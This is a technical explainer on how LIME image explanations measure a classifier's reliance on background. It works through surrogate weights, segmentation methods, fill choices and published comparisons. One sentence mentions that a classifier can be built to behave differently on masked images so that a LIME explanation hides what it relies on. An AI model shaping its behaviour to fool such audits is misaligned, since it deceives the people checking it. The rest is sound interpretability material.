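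The LIME package's default for images is 1,000 samples. The slides for a later talk, Garreau and Mardaoui's *What does LIME really see in images?* (2022), give the default as 5,000, possibly because that is the package's default for tabular data.

Some users change the defaults. One of the scripts that Snyk reproduces uses black fill, much finer patches and 10,000 samples, while another replaces quickshift with a different algorithm. Other packages have their own versions of LIME. DEEL's *LIME*, the manual page for the Xplique explanation toolbox, lists defaults of 150 samples, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 45. The description "LIME with default settings" is therefore incomplete unless it names the package.

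### What a surrogate weight measures

The weights have a simple meaning when the kernel is very wide. Every masked picture then counts equally. Suppose also that there are enough samples for every combination of patches to turn up equally often. The coin tosses are independent, so knowing that the snow is visible gives no information about whether the sky is, and least squares ends up fitting each patch as if it were the only one. For a single patch that is either hidden (0) or shown (1), the best line runs through the average score at 0 and the average score at 1. Its slope is the difference:

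wⱼ = (mean score with patch j shown) − (mean score with patch j hidden).

Garreau and Mardaoui reach this result from a general formula that holds for any kernel width. They write it as

wⱼ = 2 · ( mean score with patch j shown − mean score over all masked pictures ),

which is the same thing. Patch j is visible in half of the pictures, so the overall mean lies midway between the two group means, and twice the distance to the midpoint is the whole distance.

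The masked pictures can be arranged in 2^(d−1) pairs that differ only in patch j. The patch's weight is the average change in score across these pairs when the patch goes from hidden to shown. If a picture has only two patches, object and background, there are two pairs for the background. The pair with the object visible gives the result of the removal test, and the pair with the object hidden gives the result of the background-only test. The background's weight is the average of these two direct test results and does not involve a swap.

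With 60 patches, the complete photograph belongs to only one of the 2⁵⁹ pairs for each patch, so the effect of removing a patch from the complete photograph has almost no influence on that patch's weight. The weight describes what the patch adds to a picture that is already about half hidden. A classifier may behave quite differently on such pictures, for instance if it recognises a wolf easily from the whole animal but needs the snow once the head is hidden.

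DIANNA, a package that wraps LIME, uses a very wide kernel by default, with a width of 25. Cosine distance between these lists never exceeds 1, so at that width a picture with most of its patches hidden counts almost exactly as much as the original.

### Three regions and eight masks

A small invented example makes the averaging visible. A photograph has three patches: the animal A, the snow S and the sky K. Each is 1 when shown and 0 when hidden, and the classifier's score for "wolf" is

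f = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.5S + 0.1AS.

The animal adds 0.3 by itself and the snow adds 0.5. The last term adds another 0.1 when both are visible. The sky has no effect. Three patches allow only eight masks, so we can evaluate all of them instead of sampling.

| Animal | Snow | Sky | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| hidden | hidden | shown | 0.1 | 0.075 |
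| hidden | shown | hidden | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| hidden | shown | shown | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| shown | hidden | hidden | 0.4 | 0.425 |
| shown | hidden | shown | 0.4 | 0.425 |
| shown | shown | hidden | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| shown | shown | shown | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The weights follow from the means, with every mask counting equally:

animal: (0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35

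snow: (0.6 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55

sky: 0.525 − 0.525 = 0.

The last column of the table uses these weights and w₀ = 0.075. The surrogate is off by 0.025 on every mask because a weighted sum has no term for the animal and the snow together, but R squared is still 0.994.

Removing the snow from the full picture lowers the score by 0.6, from 1.0 to 0.4. Adding the snow to an empty picture raises it by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. The animal is visible in two of the four pairs for snow and hidden in the other two, so the snow's weight is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.55. The animal's weight is likewise the average of its two effects, 0.4 and 0.3, which is 0.35.

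Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME is linear in the classifier, which gives a quicker way to get the same numbers. If a score is the sum of two parts, its explanation is the sum of the explanations of the parts, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty. The term 0.3A gives the animal 0.3, the term 0.5S gives the snow 0.5, and the joint term 0.1AS gives 0.05 to each. LIME therefore attributes to the background half of the extra score that the wolf and the snow add only when they appear together.

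At the default kernel width of 0.25, the weights for the same eight masks would be about 0.38 for the animal and 0.58 for the snow. Both are closer to the effects in the full image because masks with more patches visible count more.

### From weights to background share

To turn the weights into one figure, someone has to outline the object and sort the patches into those inside it and those outside. The background share is then

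background share = Σ |wⱼ| over patches outside the object / Σ |wⱼ| over all patches.

In the example, this is (0.55 + 0)/(0.35 + 0.55 + 0) = 61%. Patches that cross the outline need a rule, such as assigning each one to the side where most of its pixels lie.

The background's 61% share doesn't show how large the weights are. A classifier with the score 0.9 + 0.03A + 0.05S + 0.01AS also has a background share of 61%, yet removing the snow from the full picture lowers its score by only 0.06. An explanation should therefore report the weights along with the share. Even then, as with classifiers A and B, we can't tell how replacing the snow with grass would change the score, because the formula for f has no value for grass.

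The background share uses absolute values because a background that lowers the score also influences the classifier. Suppose the sky slightly lowered the "wolf" score, so that f had an extra term −0.1K. The sky's weight would be −0.1 and the background share would be (0.55 + 0.1)/(0.35 + 0.55 + 0.1) = 65%. However, with absolute values, random errors in the weights no longer cancel out, so a background made of many irrelevant patches can accumulate a share from noise.

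### What the usual display leaves out

Most people see a photograph with some patches outlined and never see the background share. The default display leaves out much of what makes up that share.

The display drops patches with negative weights first. In the example with the sky at −0.1, it outlines the animal and the snow. Even a viewer who knew the weights of those two patches would calculate 61% instead of 65%, and would not know that the sky plays a part. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number and size of the negative weights.

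The limit of five patches can mislead viewers much more. Suppose a photograph has 60 patches, five on the animal and 55 in the background. Each animal patch has a weight of 0.05 and each background patch 0.01. The animal's weights add up to 0.25 and the background's to 0.55, so the background share is 69%. But the display outlines only five patches, all of them on the animal. If the classifier is this weighted sum, hiding the whole background would lower the score by 0.55, yet the picture seems to prove that the classifier has learned what a wolf looks like. This case is plausible because snow, grass, water and sky often cover most of a photograph, so the weight can be spread thinly over many background patches.

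Limiting the display to the highest-weighted patches can also exaggerate the role of the background. If five background patches each have a weight of 0.05 and ten animal patches each have a weight of 0.04, a display of the top five patches shows only background, although the background accounts for 38% of the total weight.

The outlines also don't show how large the weights are. The default minimum weight is zero, so a patch with a weight of 0.001 can get the same outline as one with 0.55 if it is among the top five. Viewers are then likely to judge importance by area, and a large patch of snow looks important whatever its weight.

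The LIME package has two settings called "num_features". One controls the display, and the other limits how many patches the surrogate may use. The limit defaults to 100,000, which is effectively no limit. If someone set it to 10 for the 60-patch photograph, the software would keep the ten patches with the largest weights and refit the surrogate with those alone. These would be the five on the animal and five of the 55 in the background, so the background share would be 0.05/0.30, or 17%, instead of 69%. K-Lasso in the 2016 paper discards patches in the same way. A background share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many patches were allowed into the fit.

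A display limit, by contrast, only hides weights. The software fits them before it draws the outlines, and it can return the full list, sorted by absolute size, together with w₀ and R squared. Anyone who doubts a published LIME picture can ask for that list and the map of patches, outline the object, and calculate the background share without running the classifier again.

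## Dividing the image into regions

LIME's weights can only be interpreted alongside the map of patches they were fitted to. Each patch gets one weight, so if a patch contains part of a wolf's leg and some snow, their contributions can't be separated afterwards. The total weight of the same snow can also be 1 or almost 0, depending on how many patches the software divides it into.

### What each method does at the animal's outline

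Quickshift, LIME's default, links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density of similar pixels around it. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a patch. This normally separates dark fur from snow, but it may put white fur and snow in the same patch. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* that the user can't directly set the number or size of the patches.

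SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) does let the user choose the number of patches, k. It places k centres on a regular grid, S pixels apart, and assigns each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance

D = √( colour difference² + (distance in pixels / S)² · m² ).

It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats. The compactness setting, m, controls how much position counts relative to colour.

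Suppose a picture is 300 by 300 pixels, k is 100 (so S is 30), and m is 10, the default in a widely used image library. A pixel of pale fur on a husky's leg is 12 pixels from the centre of a snow patch and 24 from the centre of a leg patch. Its colour matches the leg patch exactly and differs from the snow patch by 5 units.

distance to the snow patch: √(5² + (12/30)² · 10²) = 6.4

distance to the leg patch: √(0² + (24/30)² · 10²) = 8.0

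SLIC puts this pixel of the dog in the snow patch. If the fur were dark, 40 units from the snow in color, the pixel's distance to the snow patch would be 40.2 and it would stay with the leg. Lowering m to 1 also keeps the pale pixel with the leg, because its distance is 0.8 to the leg and 5.0 to the snow, but it makes the patches more ragged.

Schallner and colleagues describe two other common methods. Felzenszwalb's algorithm grows regions by comparing neighbouring pixels, which gives patches of very uneven size. Compact watershed treats sharp changes in brightness as ridges and floods the picture from a set of starting points, with a penalty that keeps the patches small and even. Both methods follow visible edges, so they also work poorly where the animal and the ground look alike.

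A regular grid has the same boundaries whatever the picture shows. In a 7 by 7 grid over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each square is 32 pixels wide. An animal that fills a 96 by 96 pixel area can touch 16 squares. Only four of these lie entirely inside the animal, and the other 12 contain both animal and background.

Newer methods segment images with foundation models trained on large image collections to outline objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME that mainly uses a model called SAM (Segment Anything). SAM outlines whatever it finds at the points of a 32 by 32 grid. DSEG-LIME discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels and, when one outline lies inside another, such as a car door inside a car, keeps the larger. It then assigns pixels outside every outline to the nearest region.

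SAM usually separates an animal from the ground much better than colour clustering does, but this last step can undo some of that. If SAM leaves a strip of snow unassigned and the wolf is the nearest region, hiding the "wolf" also hides the snow. SAM can also fail to divide an image at all, as it did with a photograph of a hermit crab on sand that SLIC still divided. LIME can't compare the crab with the sand when both are in the same region.

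### Patches that contain both animal and ground

Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built *ExpLIMEable*, a tool for exploring LIME explanations of brain scans, which lets users compare four segmentation methods on the same scan. One reason they give for comparing methods is that LIME can't distinguish parts of a large superpixel that mean different things.

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification* (Keak, 2026) compares explanations of a photo of a golden retriever on a road, using different numbers of SLIC patches. With 30 patches, some contained both dog and road, and the explanation highlighted the road along with the dog. With 100, the two were mostly separate. With 200, the highlighted patches were so small that they were hard to interpret. Keak chose 100 because the patches showed recognisable features, such as ears and eyes. This makes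 the explanation easier to read, but it doesn't establish that the weights are right.

Suppose a patch that is 60% snow and 40% leg has a weight of 0.3. That weight might come entirely from the leg in one classifier and entirely from the snow in another, but their explanations would be identical. If each patch is classed as object or background by the majority of its pixels, the background share includes the whole 0.3 in both cases.

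A patch can get a large weight even if it contains only a tiny part of what the classifier uses. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a chosen shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. With black fill, if the shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape crosses into a second patch, each of the two gets about 0.5, however little of the shape the second contains. An explanation could therefore wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on background. If a classifier recognises wolves by a complete ear and the tip of the ear falls in a patch of sky, that patch gets half of the total weight, although the classifier never uses the sky.

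### How splitting the background changes its weight

Smaller patches reduce this mixing but divide the background into more pieces. For example, suppose a classifier depends only on snow, which covers p patches. Its score is 1 when all the snow is visible and 0 when all of it is hidden. With a very wide kernel, a patch's weight is the average change in score from showing that patch, taken over every combination of the other patches.

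If the classifier needs all p patches, showing one of them changes the score only when the other p − 1 are already visible. Each is visible half of the time, so the weight is

w = 1/2^(p−1).

This is Garreau and Mardaoui's result for the shape detector, with the snow as the shape. With the snow split into p = 4 patches, the other three patches have eight combinations, and the fourth changes the output in only one of them, so its weight is 1/8, or 0.125. The four weights add up to 0.5. With p = 8, each weight is 1/128, or 0.0078, and the total falls to 0.06.

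Now suppose any one patch of snow is enough. Showing a patch changes the score only when all the others are hidden, which is just as rare, so the weights are the same. If each patch instead adds 1/p to the score regardless of the others, each gets a weight of 1/p and the weights always sum to 1.

The total can also exceed 1. If any three of five patches are enough, showing a patch changes the output only when exactly two of the other four are visible. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of those four, so each patch gets 6/16, or 0.375, and the five add up to 1.875.

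| How the score depends on the snow | Patches of snow | Weight of each | Total weight | R squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of these rules, snow as one region | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All needed, or any one enough | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| All needed, or any one enough | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Patches add up | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Patches add up | 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Any three enough | 5 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 0.70 |

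Removing all the snow lowers the score by exactly 1 in every row. An R squared as low as 0.03 is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low. The LIME software's default kernel hardly changes the weights. With about 60 patches in the whole picture, it raises the 0.125 by roughly 0.01 if all four patches are needed and lowers it by roughly 0.01 if any one is enough.

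The effect is much larger at the patch counts people use. Suppose 55 of a photograph's 60 patches are snow, and any visible piece of snow makes the classifier output "wolf". The chance of hiding all 55 by coin toss is about one in 36 million billion, so all 1,000 masked pictures get the same score and LIME gives the snow a weight of zero. If the classifier outputs "wolf" only when at least 28 of the 55 patches are visible, each patch gets a weight of about 0.108, for a total of about 5.9. Real classifiers are probably less extreme than either example, but a large, uniform background like snow is likely to be redundant, because a small piece of it looks much like the rest.

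A classifier may also need both the animal and the snow, so that hiding all of either one lowers its score from 1 to 0. The background share then depends on how many patches each covers.

| Patches | Background share if every patch is needed | Background share if one patch of each is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 animal, 1 snow | 50% | 50% |
| 2 animal, 6 snow | 75% | 12.5% |
| 6 animal, 2 snow | 25% | 87.5% |

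In the first column of percentages, every patch has the same weight, so the share is the snow's fraction of the patches. In the second column, when there are two animal patches and six snow patches, showing a snow patch matters only if the other five are hidden (1/32) and at least one animal patch is visible (3/4). Its weight is 0.023, and the six add up to 0.14. Showing an animal patch matters only if the other one is hidden (1/2) and at least one snow patch is visible (63/64). Its weight is 0.49, and the two add up to 0.98. Someone reading that explanation would conclude that the classifier mostly uses the animal, although the classifier fails completely when the snow is hidden.

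DSEG-LIME's optional second round can create such an imbalance by splitting only the regions that scored highest in the first round. If the wolf scored highest, the second round splits it but leaves the snow whole, which changes the background share even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### Comparisons on photographs and blood cells

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and weighting on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. They covered each photograph step by step, once starting with the pixels the explanation ranked least important and once with those it ranked most important, and averaged the classifier's score over the steps. Their measure is the first average minus the second, in percentage points. Higher is better because, with a good ranking, the score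 stays high for longer in the first case and falls quickly in the second.

LIME scored 15.0 with a 7 by 7 grid and 17.4 with SLIC using 49 starting centres. Replacing LIME's regression with the formulas of three other methods made less difference, with scores of 14.6 to 15.8 on the grid and 17.1 to 18.0 with SLIC. When a paper finds one explanation method better than another, the difference may therefore come from their default segmentations.

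Pihlgren and Främling also faded the edges of each patch, so that a pixel near a border is partly hidden when the patch on either side is hidden, and gets a mixture of the two patches' weights. This raised LIME's score with SLIC to 18.2. At an animal's outline, though, the mixing makes it harder to tell how much of the weight belongs to the background.

Schallner and colleagues trained a classifier to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells and marked by hand the part of each cell that showed the infection. They then compared segmentations by how well LIME's top patch matched the marked area in 85 correctly classified infected cells. They divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered together. This ratio averaged 0.52 for default quickshift, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's algorithm, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for compact watershed.

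This is weaker evidence against quickshift than it looks, because Schallner and colleagues had tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this same score. Tuned quickshift reached 0.89. More importantly, the score measures agreement with people. If the classifier had used a stain elsewhere in the picture, a segmentation that revealed this would have scored badly, and the tuning would have rejected it.

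Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME on 100 pictures, 97 of them real, and adjusted the four conventional methods to give similar numbers of regions, about 21 on average. Hiding the highlighted regions changed the prediction for 72 pictures with SAM's regions and for 33 to 44 with the conventional methods. When only the highlighted regions were visible, the prediction stayed the same for 77 pictures with SAM and for 68 to 79 with the others.

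The large difference in the first test is what we would expect from the splitting example. SAM often makes the whole object one region, so hiding that region leaves little to recognise, whereas hiding two or three ordinary superpixels may leave most of the animal visible. This helps SAM's explanations find the object, but the result is much weaker evidence about background, because Knab and colleagues didn't replace backgrounds or use classifiers with a known reliance on them. Their user study measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. In it, 87 people gave SAM's explanations an average of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the best conventional method.

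### A hidden shortcut in scanned documents

A better test of segmentation is whether it helps LIME find a known spurious signal. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) uses one from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes. Many of the documents carry identification codes specific to their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut.

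Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the collection and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, using black as the fill. They compared quickshift and SLIC with a plain 4 by 4 grid, boxes around text found by character-recognition software, and combinations that keep the boxes whole and divide the rest of the page with a grid.

In the table below, rank agreement is the correlation between the rankings from repeated runs with new random masks, where 1 means identical rankings. Deletion is the average score as regions are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. Insertion is the average score as they are added back in that order, so higher is better. The last column is the difference between deletion and insertion, which is essentially Pihlgren and Främling's measure on a scale up to 1.

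| Regions | Rank agreement | R squared | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
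| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

(The text of the paper gives the 4 by 4 grid a deletion score of 0.389, but its table has 0.126.)

Quickshift has the second-best deletion score among the nine, but its insertion score, which should be high, is just as low. The classifier's confidence seems to collapse whenever black patches cover part of the page, in any order, so quickshift's ranking is almost worthless here.

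The grid's rank agreement of 0.975 is less impressive than it looks because the grid has only 16 regions, and random masks can estimate 16 weights much more precisely than a hundred. A grid can produce nearly the same ranking every time even if one region combines a code, a heading and blank paper. The small number of regions may also explain why the grid beats SLIC on documents but loses to it on photographs, where Pihlgren and Främling used about the same number of regions for both.

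If everything outside the text boxes stays visible throughout, as the description suggests, it can't receive any weight in the explanation. Table lines, margins and stamps that the software doesn't read as text would then never show up, however much the classifier relied on them.

Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents by hand for the identification codes. With text boxes, the code was the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC patches, it ranked in the top five in only five of those 15. In the other ten, it ranked about 39th on average and 71st in one case. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the paper around it. Someone who looked only at the usual five outlined patches would have missed the shortcut in two thirds of these 15 documents.

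The comparison doesn't show how often either segmentation is right. Telnoff and colleagues report no direct test on the 15 documents, such as replacing the code with one from another class, and the classifier may also have used the code in some of the remaining 45. But both explanations were of the same classifier, so at least one must be misleading about the code in those ten documents. The superpixel explanations are more likely to be the misleading ones, because earlier studies had found this shortcut without relying on LIME's text boxes.

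### Repeating the explanation with larger regions

Anyone who can run the classifier can check how much an explanation depends on its patches by repeating it with coarser regions, for example with 100, 50 and 25 SLIC patches, and adding up the background weights each time. It is better to keep the weights' signs when adding, so that random errors partly cancel out. If the total hardly changes, the patches probably contribute separately. If it changes a lot, the original background share reflects the segmentation as much as the classifier.

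The second step is to make the whole background one region. The tester outlines the animal, keeps the patches inside the outline, and gives all the other pixels the same region number. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes a version of LIME that accepts hand-drawn regions, which makes this step easier. If the eight patches of snow in the earlier example become one region, their total weight rises from 0.06 to 1. In the example where any three of five patches are enough, the total falls from 1.875 to 1.

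A rise in the score doesn't show whether the classifier needed all the snow or just some of it. To find out, the tester can hide a single patch of snow in the otherwise complete photograph. The score falls sharply if the classifier needs every patch and stays the same if any one patch is enough.

It also helps to outline the animal twice, once tightly and once a few pixels further out. If the background's weight drops sharply with the wider outline, that weight probably came from ear tips, fur or shadows at the animal's edge. If the classifier still depends strongly on the single background region, dividing that region by hand into snow, sky and trees can then show which part matters.

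Merging the animal's patches as well leaves only two regions and four possible masked pictures. The tester can run all four, which avoids sampling noise, and compare the scores to see the effect of removing the background. With 2 animal patches and 6 snow patches, merging raises the background's share from a misleading 12.5% to 50%, and the four scores show that the classifier needs both the animal and the snow.

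A single background region still needs care, because hiding it changes most of the picture at once. Telnoff and colleagues compared nine segmentations. The one that used text boxes and treated the rest of the page as one region had the highest R squared, 0.571, but by far the worst difference between insertion and deletion, −0.180. A negative difference means that the same ranking in reverse order would have scored better. Telnoff and colleagues don't explain this result. They hid the background by painting everything black except the text, so a tester who gets a large background weight this way should repeat the run with another fill before concluding that the classifier relies on background.

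## Choosing what replaces a hidden region

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME must replace each patch it hides with some fill. The patch's weight measures how the classifier's score differs between the original patch and the fill. The same patch of snow can therefore get a positive, negative or zero weight, depending on the fill.

### One patch of snow, four fills

Suppose a classifier's score is the mean brightness of the lower half of the picture, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A patch of snow with brightness 0.9 covers a quarter of that half. Its weight is a quarter of the difference in brightness between the snow and the fill:

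weight of the snow = ¼ · (0.9 − brightness of the fill).

Garreau and Mardaoui prove the general rule. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with coefficient λᵤ for pixel u, then

wⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (original pixel u − fill pixel u),

summed over the pixels in patch j. The kernel width has no effect on this result. The table applies the rule to three kinds of ground, each covering a quarter of the lower half.

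| Patch and its brightness | Own mean colour | Grey (0.5) | Black (0) | White (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow, 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.225 | −0.025 |
| Wet tarmac, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Dark water, 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.025 | −0.225 |

All twelve weights are correct for the same classifier. With white fill, snow gets a negative weight, so LIME's usual display would leave it out. With black fill, dark water gets almost no weight. In an extreme case from Garreau and Mardaoui, an all-black patch in an image of a handwritten digit gets zero weight with black fill, although the classifier's coefficients are high there.

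If real grass with a brightness of 0.4 replaced the snow, the score would fall by 0.125. None of the four fills gives the snow a weight of 0.125, because none is as bright as the grass.

### Mean colour on snow, sky and water

The column of zeros comes from the LIME software's default, which fills each hidden patch with its own mean colour. This keeps the patch's total brightness the same, so hiding a patch can't change this classifier's score unless the patch crosses the middle of the picture. All the masked pictures therefore get practically the same score, and the explanation shows no reliance on the bright ground that determines it. Garreau and Mardaoui warn in general terms that a patch that matters can get a weight near zero if the fill is close to the original.

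Real classifiers respond to more than average brightness, but filling a region with its mean color still changes uniform backgrounds very little. The pixels in a patch of snow, clear sky or calm water are all close to their mean, so the patch looks much the same after it is "hidden". The same fill erases the eye and markings from a patch on a wolf's face. Because this default fill removes more from the animal than from the background, the background share can be low even for a classifier that depends heavily on the snow.

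The husky experiment might have turned out differently with this default. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, which darkens snow considerably. If their classifier did respond to brightness at the bottom of the picture, mean-colour fill could have left the snow with hardly any weight. (Van Busschbach's 2023 reproduction compared grey with black, and both are far from the colour of snow.)

Filling a region with its mean colour is useful as a second run because it removes texture. Rippled water, for example, loses its ripples but stays blue. If the water has a large weight with grey fill and almost none with its own mean colour, the classifier probably responds to the water's colour or brightness, or to the grey fill itself. If the weight is large with both fills, texture is a more likely cause.

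"Mean colour" can also refer to different fills. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the mean colour of the whole image. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists "mean pixel intensity" as an example fill, which could be the mean of a patch or of the whole image. Other researchers use the mean of the training set, which for ImageNet is a mid-grey. In a snowy photograph with a mean brightness of 0.8, filling with the whole-image mean would give the snow patch a weight of 0.025, a quarter of its weight with the grey fill.

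### When the score falls because the picture looks broken

A fill that differs strongly from the background has the opposite problem. As with classifier A, the score may fall just because so much flat color makes the picture unlike the classifier's training images.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give the example of a freight car that the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowers this to 0.391. When LIME greys out much of the background and leaves the car visible, the probability falls to 0.003. The comparison can't separate the effect of losing the background from the effect of the grey itself, because the second picture contains far more grey, in irregular pieces. The larger drop therefore doesn't establish that the background matters more than the car.

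Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of LIME's grey-masked pictures, made from 200 photographs. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of them as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom with ragged grey layers. If predictions were spread evenly across the 1,000 classes, these three would get 0.3%. The classifier may well be responding to the pattern of grey pieces, which can look like a jigsaw puzzle, rather than to the loss of background such as the snow around a wolf.

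In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect, in which the classifier responds to the fill as if it were part of the scene, missingness bias. They covered small squares of ImageNet pictures with black and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With a quarter of each picture covered, the new predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones. When half was covered, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

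Predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues covered the least salient squares first. They take this as evidence of missingness bias, since those squares should matter least. They also note that less salient squares tend to be in the background. This weakens the argument when the question is background reliance, because a classifier that relied on background would also change its predictions early. The maze and crossword predictions are stronger evidence of the bias, because missing background doesn't explain them.

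Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, used a statistical test to check whether LIME's masked pictures could have come from the same distribution as training pictures of the predicted class. They rejected this for all 188 ImageNet pictures in their results, and the classifier's outputs differed too. But the test compares many versions of one photograph with many different photographs, so it would probably find a difference even if the masking did no damage.

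### How damage becomes background weight

An invented classifier shows how missingness bias can produce a false alarm. A photograph has 60 patches, 10 on the animal and 50 in the background. The classifier ignores what the background shows, but every painted patch costs it a little confidence, wherever the patch is:

score = 0.1 + 0.04 · (animal patches visible) + 0.005 · (all patches visible).

Each animal patch gets a weight of 0.045 and each background patch 0.005. The weights total 0.45 for the animal and 0.25 for the background, so the background share is 36%. The surrogate fits perfectly, yet replacing the background with any other real scene would leave the score at 0.8.

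Stronger damage can make the weights meaningless, because if the score is close to zero in almost every masked picture, the surrogate has little to fit except noise. Agarwal and Nguyen show this for a picture of a kuvasz, a white dog. The classifier gave the grey-masked versions a near-zero probability of being a kuvasz and labelled four of the five examples "paper towel". LIME highlighted different patches with each new set of random masks. If all 60 weights in the invented photograph were noise of about the same size, the background share would be about 83%, because 50 of the 60 patches are background.

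To measure how much the fill affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fills (black, white and six strong colours such as red and cyan) and compared the top patches for each pair of fills. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones. Bright red is a harsher fill than grey, so the usual choices might agree better. But a neutral colour does not solve the problem. When they repeated their masking tests with the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture and random coloured pixels, the results closely matched those for black. Blurring the hidden squares caused less bias, but the blurred content was often still recognisable. They didn't test filling each patch with its own mean colour. Like blurring, this keeps the local colour, so it probably also causes less bias but leaves some content recognisable.

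A classifier can also be built to behave differently on masked images than on ordinary ones, so a reassuring LIME explanation is weak evidence when the classifier's builder has a reason to hide something.

### Leaving the region out altogether

Some classifiers don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden squares and ran the network on the rest. The predictions then stayed stable much longer, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Painting the squares black also disrupted the transformer's predictions less than ResNet-50's, though more than deleting the tokens did.

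Deleting tokens requires access to the network's code and can remove part of the animal. Jain and colleagues delete a whole token if any of its pixels belong to a hidden patch, so hiding the snow can also remove a strip of the wolf up to 15 pixels wide. Deleting tokens gives a cleaner test of removing the background, but it still doesn't test the effect of swapping in a different one.

The other remedy is to retrain the classifier on pictures with half of the squares missing, so that masked pictures are no longer unusual. This worked for ResNet-50. Before retraining, hiding the top patches from its own LIME explanation changed its predictions about as fast as hiding random patches. Afterwards, its own explanation did better than the others. However, the explanation then describes the retrained classifier, which may rely on background either more or less than the original did.

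Jain and colleagues also noticed that LIME highlighted the foreground more often for the transformer and the retrained network than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the background weight in ordinary explanations may therefore come from the paint used to cover hidden regions. But the transformer and the retrained network may also rely less on background, and comparing highlighted patches can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

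### Painting in a plausible scene

LIME-G, Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME, changes only what replaces the hidden patches. It gives the photograph and a map of those patches to an inpainting model, a neural network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. The model fills the patches with content that suits what is still visible.

Filling in the hidden region with a generative model removes much of the visible damage. The predictions for LIME-G's pictures were spread almost evenly over the classes, without the surplus of "jigsaw puzzle" predictions. In a related test, Agarwal and Nguyen moved a square across each of 1,000 photographs. Outside the object's bounding box, a grey square changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while a square filled in by the model changed it by 0.04.

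The difference of 0.05 may not be the amount by which grey overstates background reliance, because on uniform backgrounds generated fill can hide reliance just as mean-colour fill does. An inpainting model will normally fill a hole surrounded by snow with more snow, so the score stays the same even if the classifier depends completely on the background. Generated fill can also hide reliance on the object. In the freight car example, the inpainting model completed the part of the car behind the square.

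If LIME hides nearly all of the background, the inpainting model has only the animal to work from. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with 50 photographs of birds. When they hid the bird, the model painted a realistic empty scene, but when they hid the background, it painted feathers and beaks there. Its training had prepared it for the first task but not the second. This is a serious problem for testing background reliance, because the altered picture has lost its scenery and gained pieces of bird. The extra pieces may keep the "bird" score high when losing the background would have lowered it, or the odd result may itself lower the score. Treating the whole background as one region avoids the effects of splitting it but produces this kind of picture.

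### Localization scores reward the wrong thing

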